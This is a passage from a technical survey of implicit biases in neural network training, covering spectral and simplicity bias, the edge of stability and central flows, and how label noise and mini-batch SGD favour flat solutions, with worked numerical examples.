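The same is true of the preference for low frequencies, which Rahaman and co-authors named spectral bias in 2019. The simplest explanation comes from the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed and the errors e on the training points therefore follow de/dt = −Ke. Each entry of K is the kernel's value for a pair of training points. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt). At time 5, a part with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its initial error left, while a part with λ = 0.1 has 61%. For ReLU networks, the large eigenvalues generally belong to functions that vary slowly with the input, so training fits those functions first.

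This order differs from the order in the two-mode task. In the lazy regime, the architecture and inputs determine how fast the network learns each part before training starts, and doubling the target doubles the error without changing how fast it shrinks proportionally. By contrast, a linear network with small starting weights learns stronger links between input and output faster.

The architecture can strengthen or weaken the preference. *SimBa* (2024), which proposes a network design for reinforcement learning, cites earlier Fourier analysis in which normalisation layers, ReLU units and residual connections all favoured low-frequency patterns.

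### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The best-known evidence that trained networks rely on simple features comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Its datasets contain several features that each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, a single threshold between the classes, while a 5-slab feature needs four because the classes alternate across five bands.

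Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 more complex 5-slab features. To find out which features a network used, they replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples, which destroys its link to the label. They then scored how well the network ranked the examples, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the linear feature alone lowered the score to 0.5. Scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could have used the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data when the linear feature was removed.

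The result also held for images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digits. Scrambling the photographs had no effect, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could correctly classify only 95% of examples, and combined it with 7-slab features that could classify all of them. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy and did not use the slabs, whatever the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong.

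A network can keep relying on the simple feature it learns first because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Once that feature classifies most examples correctly, little gradient remains for learning the others. Shah and colleagues prove that after a constant number of gradient steps, a ReLU network with one hidden layer relies on the linear feature, with weights roughly √d times larger than those on a competing 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem covers only an early point in training, so it does not rule out the slab feature catching up later.

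Tsoy and Konstantinov study the later stage of training. If a four-neuron network trained on the XOR data with a logistic loss converges to one neuron per cluster, as it did in their simulations, then the weights of a much wider network converge in direction to the same four features, and the share of all other features goes to zero.

They tested this on stacked pictures with all ten classes, using a ResNet-18 with small starting weights. At intervals during training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's last-layer features and measured how accurately it recognised the photographs in test pictures where the digits no longer matched. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. With a small penalty on the classifier's weights, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did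 not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. Late training therefore seems to have shrunk the signal from the photographs without erasing it.

Simple features do not always stop a network from learning more complex ones. The image classifiers of Belrose and colleagues moved on to higher-order statistics, and the transformers of Rende and colleagues kept learning larger interactions. In the stacked pictures, the digits alone were enough to bring the training loss close to zero, whereas low-order statistics are not enough to classify real photographs or predict real text. The noisy linear feature is harder to explain, because the networks memorised the exceptions instead of learning a better rule.

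### Does "simple" mean the same thing each time?

The results above use several definitions of "simple", and some of them coincide in particular settings.

| Simple means | Evidence for an order of learning | Where it coincides with another notion |
|---|---|---|
| Few units | two-layer networks with small starting weights | with low rank, in linear networks |
| Low rank | linear networks and matrix products | with low bottleneck rank, when the function is linear |
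| Low bottleneck rank | first escape in deep ReLU networks | with low rank, when the function is linear |
| Low-order statistics | image classifiers and transformers | with low-degree polynomials, whose averages depend only on low-order statistics |
| Low frequency | lazy regime | with few interacting inputs, when every input is +1 or −1 |
| Few straight pieces | slab datasets | with few ReLU neurons, when there is one input |

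Sparse parity shows how these notions of simplicity differ. Suppose each example has 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. A network needs only a few neurons to compute this label, whichever three inputs matter, so the task is simple in the sense of Zhang, Saxe and Latham. But the label is a high-frequency function of the inputs, and no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with it. The gradient therefore gives very little information about which of the 161,700 possible triples determines the label.

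*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that learning a product of a few inputs can take a much richer network than representing it. Richness here is the number of distinct responses the network's neurons provide at the start of training. For a product of k out of D inputs, the number needed for the gradient to carry a signal above the noise grows like D^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the level of noise in the gradient. With k = 3 and fixed noise, doubling D quadruples the number needed. The result assumes that the first layer stays fixed until the gradient carries such a signal.

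Gradient descent learns a function faster when the simpler parts help it find the rest. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure this with the leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs that training has to discover at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The longer function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because training can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. They conjecture, and prove for some two-layer networks, that training time grows like d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and like d³ for a leap of 3, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, training would then learn the longer function about a hundred times faster than the product.

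## What does a large learning rate add?

Most of the results so far concern very small steps, for which gradient descent stays close to gradient flow. Larger steps add a limit on curvature, because gradient descent cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply for its learning rate. In neural networks, the curvature often reaches this limit long before training ends and then stays near it as training continues.

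### Why sharp minima are unstable

On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S is below 1/η, x shrinks towards zero without changing sign. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, x changes sign at every step but still gets closer to zero. If S is above 2/η, x changes sign and moves further from zero at every step.

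In the linear model with x = (1, 2) and target 5, the loss has curvature 5 along the direction (1, 2), so the learning rate has to stay below 0.4 for training to converge. At η = 0.5, the error changes sign and grows by half at every step. At η = 0.4, starting from (0, 0), w alternates between (0, 0) and (2, 4). Neither point fits the data, but their average, (1, 2), does.

With many weights, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, unless it starts with no component along the unstable directions, which has probability zero for random weights.

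All solutions of the linear model have the same sharpness, so the limit cannot favour one over another. In the diagonal network w = u² − v², the sharpness at an interpolating solution is

4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²).

The sharpness at a solution is at least 4|w₁| + 16|w₂|, and it is close to this bound when training starts from tiny weights. The bound is 40 at (0, 2.5), 36 at (1, 2) and 20 at (5, 0). Gradient flow from tiny weights ends near (0, 2.5), but gradient descent can settle there only if η is at most 0.05. At η = 0.06 the sharpness limit, 2/η, is 33.3, so gradient descent cannot settle at any solution with w₂ above 1.67.

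### The edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and three co-authors trained neural networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that training works even though the sharpness does not stay below 2/η throughout. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) recounts this finding and illustrates it with a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss and η = 0.01.

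The limit in that run was 200. The sharpness rose during early training, a tendency that the 2021 paper named progressive sharpening, and reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time, and the loss started to rise. The network moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200 instead of diverging, and the oscillation died down. The sharpness then rose slowly again and the cycle repeated. A second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. The loss spiked many times but fell over the long run.

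This phase is called the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, but Cohen and colleagues say that theory does not yet explain one part of it, progressive sharpening, which they take as given.

### How bouncing lowers the curvature

In 2023, Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden drop in sharpness by a mechanism they called self-stabilisation. It depends on third derivatives, which standard analyses of gradient descent leave out. The simplest case is the loss ½yx², a valley whose floor is the line x = 0 and whose curvature across the floor is y. The gradient with respect to y is x²/2, which is 0.005 at both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. As x jumps from side to side, its steps cancel out, but every step lowers y, and so lowers the curvature.

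The same calculation works for any smooth loss. Suppose the weights fluctuate around an average w̄, so that w = w̄ + δ, where δ has mean zero and covariance Σ. Expanding the gradient gives

∇L(w̄ + δ) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + Hδ + ½∇(δᵀHδ),

where H is the Hessian at w̄, and the last gradient treats δ as fixed. On averaging, the middle term disappears because δ has mean zero, while δδᵀ becomes Σ. The average weights therefore move along

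−∇L(w̄) − ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩,

where ⟨H, Σ⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.

The second term is a force towards lower curvature in whichever directions the weights fluctuate. It applies whatever causes the fluctuations, as long as they average to zero and are small enough for higher-order terms to be negligible. In full-batch training, the weights bounce along the top eigenvector of the Hessian with mean square displacement σ², so the force is −½σ²∇S, which penalises the largest eigenvalue, S. Random mini-batches or noisy labels spread the fluctuations over other directions and so penalise other parts of the Hessian. Equal fluctuations in every direction would penalise its trace.

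### A cycle in numbers

Adding a slight downward slope to the valley gives L = ½yx² − 0.0001y. The slope pushes y up, so it stands in for progressive sharpening. With η = 0.3 the limit is 6.667. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.3y and adds 0.3(0.0001 − x²/2) to y. If the bounce has size 0.001 when y crosses the limit, the cycle runs approximately as follows:

| Stage | Sharpness y | Size of the bounce | What happens next |
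|---|---|---|---|
| y crosses the limit | 6.667 | 0.001 | the bounce grows |
| y peaks | 6.687 | 0.014 | the bounce now lowers y faster than the slope raises it |
| y falls back through the limit | 6.667 | 0.038 | the bounce shrinks, but y is still falling |
| y is at its lowest | 6.646 | 0.014 | the slope raises y faster than the bounce lowers it |

Then y returns to 6.667, the bounce is back to about 0.001, and the cycle starts again. Over a full cycle, x² averages 0.0002, the value at which the force from the bouncing exactly cancels the slope.

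### The central flow

In a real network the cycles are irregular, and once several eigenvalues reach the limit they are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the average path, which they call the central flow. Their argument is that since the sharpness stays near 2/η, the mean square of the bouncing must have whatever value keeps it there. For one eigenvalue at the limit this gives

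σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

In the valley above, ∇S has length 1 and the slope is 0.0001, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.0002. Substituting σ² into the equation for the average weights removes only the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

When several eigenvalues are at the limit of 2/η, σ² becomes a covariance matrix Σ. Cohen and colleagues require that no eigenvalue of the Hessian rise above the limit, that the bouncing occur only in directions whose eigenvalue is at the limit, and that Σ have no negative eigenvalues, as a covariance matrix must. Only one Σ meets these three conditions. When every eigenvalue is below the limit, Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

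A larger learning rate thus speeds up movement along the path and shrinks the region where the path can go. Within that region, it does not favor flat solutions. In the diagonal network, the sharpness limit at η = 0.04 is 50. Gradient flow from tiny weights never reaches this limit, so the learning rate has no effect on where training ends. At η = 0.06, the central flow reaches the limit of 33.3 while the second coefficient is still growing. It then moves along the boundary as the first coefficient catches up, and stops at (1.67, 1.67). Gradient descent bounces around this path and settles close to the same point. The flattest solution without negative coefficients, (5, 0), has sharpness 20, but nothing pulls training towards it once the limit is satisfied.

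The central flow also explains the erratic loss curve. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the flow. Bouncing between the valley walls keeps the weights above the valley floor, which adds tr(Σ)/η to the average loss.

### How closely it follows real training

Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the Mamba sequence model. They used small datasets because computing the flow requires repeatedly estimating the top eigenvalues and their gradients. The flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in weight space and predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the bouncing.

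In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) trained three networks, with between 30,000 and 157,000 weights, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. They started each flow from the real weights 500 or 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the limit. In all three networks, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer than gradient flow to the midpoint between successive gradient descent steps. In a longer run with a fully connected network, the central flow's error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and about twofold when a third did, but it was still more than ten times closer than gradient flow.

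The central flow matches real training less closely with larger learning rates, with ReLU units and after large spikes in the gradient. The match is also often worse with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification (called the logistic loss when there are two classes). Cohen and colleagues found that very large learning rates can make real training diverge midway, which never happens in the central flow. So the evidence is strongest for smooth networks trained on the squared loss, and weaker for the ReLU classifiers that many margin theorems describe.

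### Other optimisers have other limits

Like Adam, RMSProp divides the gradient by a running average of its size, but it has no momentum. Cohen and colleagues first analyse a simpler version with one step size for all weights. Bouncing makes the gradients larger, so the optimiser shrinks its step size, which reduces the bouncing. The step size therefore settles at 2/S, the largest stable value at the current weights, whatever learning rate the user chooses.

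In this simpler version, the learning rate affects only the strength of the curvature penalty. If the optimiser uses just the latest gradient instead of a running average, σ² is about η²/4, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the penalty. A stronger penalty often slows training at first but speeds it up later, because the weights have reached flatter regions where larger steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from their flow but kept the step size rule, training was slower over the long run.

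In the full version of RMSProp, each weight has its own step size, and the limit applies to the Hessian after rescaling by those step sizes. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising as long as the step sizes shrink to match. RMSProp and Adam can therefore find solutions that are sharper than gradient descent's limit allows.

Heavy-ball momentum with weight β on past gradients also raises the limit, to 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)). At the common value β = 0.9 this is 38/η, or 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaled sharpness has the same limit. Regis and Chewi derive central flows for both methods. With Adam's usual settings, their flow tracked training 20 to 30 times more closely than the corresponding small-step flow in two of the networks, and about six times more closely in the convolutional one.

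### When gradient descent converges to the central flow

Cohen and colleagues present their derivation as informal and support it with experiments rather than proof. The usual way to justify a continuous flow, letting the learning rate η go to zero, doesn't work here because the threshold 2/η then goes to infinity and training never reaches it.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, keeps the learning rate fixed and shrinks ε in a loss of the form g + εh, where g is a valley with a flat floor and εh is a gentle slope. As ε shrinks, the dynamics separate into three timescales. The weights bounce at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. The valley in the numerical example has this form with ε = 0.0001, so its timescales are about 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. In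 the limit, the drift is exactly the central flow, and the bounces and cycles are corrections of order √ε.

The calculation matches terms of each order in ε but does not prove that the expansion converges, so Berthier presents the results as strongly supported conjectures. Berthier also assumes that the weights approach a limiting path and that the sharpness on this path never exceeds 2/η.

The second assumption can fail. While y is below the limit, x shrinks exponentially, and if this lasts long enough, the bounce becomes too small to affect y noticeably when y crosses the limit. In one of Berthier's simulations, the sharpness kept rising for a long time, and when the bounce grew back, its force was strong enough to make training diverge. A slight slope across the valley prevented this by keeping x from reaching zero. In Regis and Chewi's experiments, rounding errors had the same effect,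 because the limited precision of the stored weights kept a disturbance of about 10⁻⁸ alive until the sharpness reached the limit.

Berthier also explains why the cycles sometimes fade. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the slower corrections can either damp or widen the cycles, depending on the third derivative across the valley. Neural networks seem to damp them consistently, but we don't yet know why. With two or more eigenvalues at the limit, the cycles generally cannot settle. The weights bounce along a single line at any moment, but they must bounce in several directions to hold several eigenvalues in place, so the line has to keep turning.

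### Following the cycles themselves

The central flow holds the sharpness S exactly at 2/η, so it cannot reproduce the first overshoot or the cycles after it. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models them with three linked equations for the centre w̄, direction u and size x of the oscillation. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu. The direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and the size grows or shrinks at the rate S − 2/η. Together, the equations bring the sharpness to 2/η, although none of them fixes it at that value.

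On a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, Edge Flow matched the loss of gradient descent about as well as the central flow did, and also reproduced the overshoot. The simplest version of Edge Flow takes about three times as much computation per step as gradient descent. Marion also found that splitting each step of the centre into eight smaller ones removed the loss spike at the onset, while the sharpness still settled at the limit. This suggests that such spikes come from coarse steps and aren't needed for stabilisation.

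Marion derives the equations from approximations that ignore higher-order terms and gives no bound on the error. The model also allows bouncing along only one direction, which is a simplification once several eigenvalues reach the limit.

### One function behind the models

Regis and Chewi had earlier proposed a model of their own, rod flow, which treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. Their November 2026 paper derives both rod flow and the central flow from one function of two points, which Litman introduced earlier that year as the edge coupling:

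A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Its gradient is zero exactly when one step of gradient descent from w leads to w′ and one step from w′ leads to w. So its stationary points are the points that gradient descent leaves unchanged and the pairs of points it alternates between forever. In the linear example with η = 0.4, (0, 0) and (2, 4) are such a pair.

Regis and Chewi rewrite this function in terms of the midpoint of the two positions and half the difference between them. Moving the midpoint downhill and the difference uphill gives a corrected version of rod flow. To get the central flow, they replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the midpoint, choose the covariance that maximises the function at each moment, and require the sharpness limit to keep holding as the weights move. This reproduces the equations that Cohen and colleagues had obtained by averaging.

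The central flow should therefore be rod flow averaged over the cycles. Regis and Chewi checked this on a network with two eigenvalues at the limit by measuring the distance between the two flows' covariance matrices, where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different. The distance was 0.69 for a single step of rod flow and 0.06 after averaging over 250 steps.

The statement about stationary points is an exact algebraic fact, and so is the link to the central flow's equations under the quadratic approximation. No one has yet proved that either flow stays close to gradient descent on a neural network. All of these models also assume full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues expect the extension to SGD to be difficult, because the randomness may not leave a single smooth path for the weights to fluctuate around.

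## What does the randomness of mini-batches add?

Mini-batches make the weights fluctuate at any learning rate, whereas the bouncing at the edge of stability arises when steps are too large for the curvature. Any fluctuation with covariance Σ pushes the weights towards lower curvature with the force −½∇⟨H, Σ⟩ from the previous section, so the effect of mini-batches depends on the Σ they produce.

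### How mini-batch noise differs from plain shaking

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on example i is eᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ), where eᵢ is the error on that example and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output. An SGD step averages these gradients over a few examples instead of all of them, and the noise is the difference between the two averages. This noise has mean zero, lies in the span of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ), and grows with the errors, so it is zero where the network fits every example exactly. Isotropic noise, which perturbs every weight independently with the same variance, is not restricted to these directions and does not shrink as the errors do.

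The structure of the noise affects where training ends. In experiments with diagonal linear networks, *Shape Matters* (2020) found that gradient descent from large starting weights did poorly on a sparse problem, while SGD with mini-batch noise or noisy labels worked. Isotropic Gaussian noise did not give a strong enough preference for small norms. The sparse solution is the flattest, but so many bad solutions are only slightly sharper that training with isotropic noise spends its time among them.

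Mini-batch noise vanishes as the network fits the data, so SGD that starts at an interpolating solution never leaves it, however poorly that solution generalizes. To study the effect of noise at these solutions, theorists usually add noise that doesn't vanish.

### Label noise, step by step

Label noise SGD adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to the targets at every step. At an interpolating solution, the covariance of the resulting gradient noise is σ²H, because the Hessian H there is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the deviation from the solution by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²σ²λ. The variance of the deviation settles where these two effects balance, at

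ησ²/(2 − ηλ).

For small η this is about ησ²/2, whatever λ is. Directions with higher curvature receive more noise, but the gradient also pulls the parameters back more strongly along them, and the two effects cancel. Σ is therefore close to ησ²/2 times the identity matrix in the directions where the loss curves, and the curvature force becomes −(ησ²/4)∇tr(H). With B examples in each batch, σ²/B replaces σ².

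This force is weak, but the loss has no gradient along the set of interpolating solutions to oppose it. Training first fits the data, and then the parameters drift slowly along this set towards a lower trace of the Hessian.

In the linear model with x = (1, 2) and target 5, nothing drifts, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. In the diagonal network w = u² − v², a single data point gives the Hessian only one non-zero eigenvalue at an interpolating solution, so the trace equals the sharpness and is lowest at w = (5, 0). Suppose the weights start at α = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.001 and the noise shifts the target by +1 or −1 at random. The network fits the data in about 300 steps, close to where gradient flow would end, and then moves as follows:

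| Steps after fitting the data | w | Trace of the Hessian | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.16, 2.42) | 39 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 million | (1.0, 2.0) | 36 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 million | (2.5, 1.25) | 30 | 3.75 |
| 1.0 million | (4.0, 0.5) | 24 | 4.5 |
| 1.4 million | (4.95, 0.03) | 20 | 5.0 |

Label noise here reverses the selection that resulted from small starting weights, and the ℓ1 norm nearly doubles. In effect, label noise minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm in which each coefficient's weight is the mean square of its input, here 1 and 4. When all inputs have the same mean square, this is equivalent to minimising the ordinary ℓ1 norm.

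With larger steps, the ηλ in the variance formula is no longer negligible, so steep directions fluctuate more than flat ones. An eigenvalue of 1/η counts about 1.4 times as much in the penalty as it would in the trace, and an eigenvalue of 1.9/η counts more than three times as much. As the largest eigenvalue approaches the limit of 2/η, it accounts for almost all of the penalty.

### Which steps are proved

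Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, gave the first proof that, for smooth models with the squared loss, an interpolating solution attracts label noise SGD exactly when it is a local minimum, among interpolating solutions, of the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖². At these solutions, this average is proportional to the trace of the loss's Hessian.

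The theorem is local. It covers about η^(−1.6) training steps, during which the weights move by about η^0.4, a distance that goes to zero as η does. At η = 0.001, the theorem covers about 63,000 steps, far too few for the drift in the table.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long runs by chaining many local analyses. They assume that the model is smooth, that η stays a fixed fraction below the stability limit, that the loss is not too flat near its minima, and that training starts close to a point of very low loss. Under these assumptions, label noise SGD comes close, within a polynomial number of steps, to a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty. A stationary point need not be the flattest solution, or even a local minimum of the penalty.

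They also tested whether label noise can improve a solution that generalizes poorly. They started a ResNet-18 from two sets of weights that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training images but scored only 76% and 48% on the test images. They then continued training with 20% of the labels flipped at random, choosing new flips at each step. From the first start, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD, and from the second it came within one percentage point. The trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose.

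In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), Li, Wang and Arora take the limit η → 0 while letting training run for a multiple of 1/η² steps, the timescale on which the drift covers a fixed distance. They assume that the interpolating solutions form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, and that gradient flow from nearby reaches it. In the limit, label noise SGD becomes gradient flow on the trace of the Hessian, confined to that surface. The theorem also covers other kinds of noise, such as isotropic noise, which makes the weights wander at random along the surface with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues rather than the trace.

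For diagonal networks, they prove that the flow reaches the global minimum of the penalty. Label noise SGD can therefore recover a sparse target from about as few examples as the smallest-ℓ1 solution needs, whatever the starting scale. Gradient descent in the lazy regime cannot do this. With 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, its expected squared error is at least 90% of the error from predicting zero. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves global convergence for a class of two-layer networks, where the flattest solution gives every neuron the same response to each training input.

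These results do not automatically carry over to ordinary mini-batches. Damian and his co-authors construct a loss on which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so no fixed penalty can describe its drift. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error went to zero with and without label noise, but test error went to zero only with label noise. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports the same contrast for products of several matrices.

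Ordinary mini-batches bias SGD towards flat regions in networks whose loss never quite reaches zero. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers from different random seeds and joined the solutions by paths of low loss. The curvature was higher along the paths than at their ends. They then placed a network part-way along a path and ran SGD, projecting each step back onto the path. The network returned to the flatter end, even where this raised the loss, and did so faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

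### Mini-batches shrink the starting scale

When a coefficient is written as w = uv, SGD steps shrink the imbalance u² − v², as the first section described. In the diagonal network w = u² − v², they instead shrink the product uᵢvᵢ, which gradient flow would keep at α². Each step multiplies this product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is the mini-batch gradient with respect to wᵢ. The product shrinks faster with mini-batches than with the full gradient because the average of a noisy gradient's square exceeds the square of its average.

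Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this into a theorem about a continuous-time model of SGD. With high probability, and for a small enough constant learning rate, training converges to the interpolating solution that minimises Q, with α replaced by

αᵢ = α exp(−2η mᵢ ∫L dt),

where mᵢ is the mean square of input i and the integral adds up the loss over the whole of training. The longer the loss stays high, the smaller the effective scale and the closer the solution is to the smallest ℓ1 norm.

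They checked the formula with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 non-zero coefficients. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, computed the effective scales from its loss curve, and ran gradient descent from those scales. Both runs ended at practically the same solution. The benefit they prove is for sparse targets; a target with many non-zero coefficients would not gain from a smaller ℓ1 norm. In their experiments, the gain also disappeared when α was very large.

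The same formula explains why label noise led to (5, 0) in the example. With label noise the gradients never vanish, so the scales keep shrinking, and log α₂ falls four times as fast as log α₁. Ordinary SGD stops shrinking the scales once it has fitted the data, usually before this difference dominates.

These results assume small steps. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* keeps the learning rate fixed and lets the number of inputs d grow. It proves that the loss on new data and the trace of the Hessian divided by d, a measure of curvature, follow smooth, predictable curves, even at learning rates too large for training to converge. For some large learning rates, the loss rose sharply while the curvature dropped. The analysis assumes Gaussian data and a fresh example at every step. Under these assumptions, only one w fits the data when every input varies, so the theory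 describes the path of SGD more than its choice among interpolating solutions. The paper also cites earlier theory in which large steps helped SGD find sparse solutions but hindered gradient descent.

### Noise that removes neurons

Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average the weight grows by 5% a step, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so almost every run ends near zero. Noise proportional to the weight has this effect, and some of the noise in SGD is of this kind.

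Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, apply the idea to sets of weights that SGD cannot leave. Two of these are familiar from saddle-to-saddle dynamics: a neuron whose weights are all zero, and a pair of identical neurons. Near such a set the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it. In one dimension, with the set at zero, the set attracts training if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

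where D measures the strength of the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The condition can hold even when L″(0) is negative, so strong noise can hold the weights at a saddle or a local maximum of the loss.

They find that a two-layer linear network trained with suitably structured noise of amplitude ζ never learns a mode whose strength is below ηζ²/2. In the earlier task with modes of strength 2 and 1, noise with ηζ² = 3 would put this threshold at 1.5, removing the weak mode and keeping the strong one. Lowering the learning rate lets the weak mode grow again, but the longer the noisy phase lasts, the closer to zero the mode starts.

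Total collapse can take a lot of noise. For a single neuron with one input weight and one output weight, trained with label noise on the point x = 1 with target 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, their condition guarantees collapse to zero only if the noise amplitude exceeds about 4.5.

In real image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights after training. Larger learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before lowering it did the same and gave higher test accuracy, although training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off long before it was lowered. This fits the theory but doesn't show that having fewer distinct neurons improved accuracy. Changing the batch size did not have the simple effect expected from the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

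### The penalty hidden in finite steps

Gradient descent with a finite learning rate does not follow gradient flow on L exactly. To a good approximation it follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In the linear example with η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent halves the error. Gradient flow over the same time leaves 61% of the error, and gradient flow on the modified loss leaves 54%. The correction therefore accounts for most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow.

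For SGD that samples batches without replacement, the extra term is η/4 times the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the batches, where L_B is the loss on batch B. That average equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients, so SGD also favours weights at which the batch gradients are similar. Researchers call this implicit gradient regularisation. The extra term is zero at every interpolating solution, so it can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path to it, whereas label noise continues to affect the weights after the network has fitted the data.

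### Can full-batch training match SGD?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, used this penalty to test whether the randomness itself matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with gradients computed on all 50,000 images, and changed the training recipe one step at a time:

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
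| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with the gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the 20-point gap came from poor optimisation, since full-batch training with the original recipe took few steps and was unstable. The penalty and the larger learning rate it allowed closed the last two points. Adding the penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy, as one would expect if SGD already applies it implicitly.

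These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. With 10 fixed variants of each image instead, and no randomness during training, the full-batch method reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Adding noise to the full gradient did not work. Additive noise lowered accuracy from 75% to 61%, and multiplicative noise raised it only from 75% to 79%.

So random sampling is not necessary for good generalisation on this task, but a preference like the one it produces does seem to help. The method penalises large gradients on each of several fixed blocks of images, which deliberately adds to full-batch training the preference that SGD has as a side effect.

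### Sharpness under SGD

With full batches, the sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there, but with mini-batches it levels off at a lower value. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) illustrated that small batches lead SGD to lower sharpness. This happens because each step uses the loss of a single batch, which can curve more steeply than the average loss over all batches.

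Take a linear model with two training points, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average loss has sharpness ½, so full-batch training is stable for learning rates η below 4. The loss on a single example has curvature 1 along its gradient, so single-example SGD needs η below 2. At η = 3, each full-batch step halves the size of both errors, while each SGD step doubles the size of the error on the example it uses.

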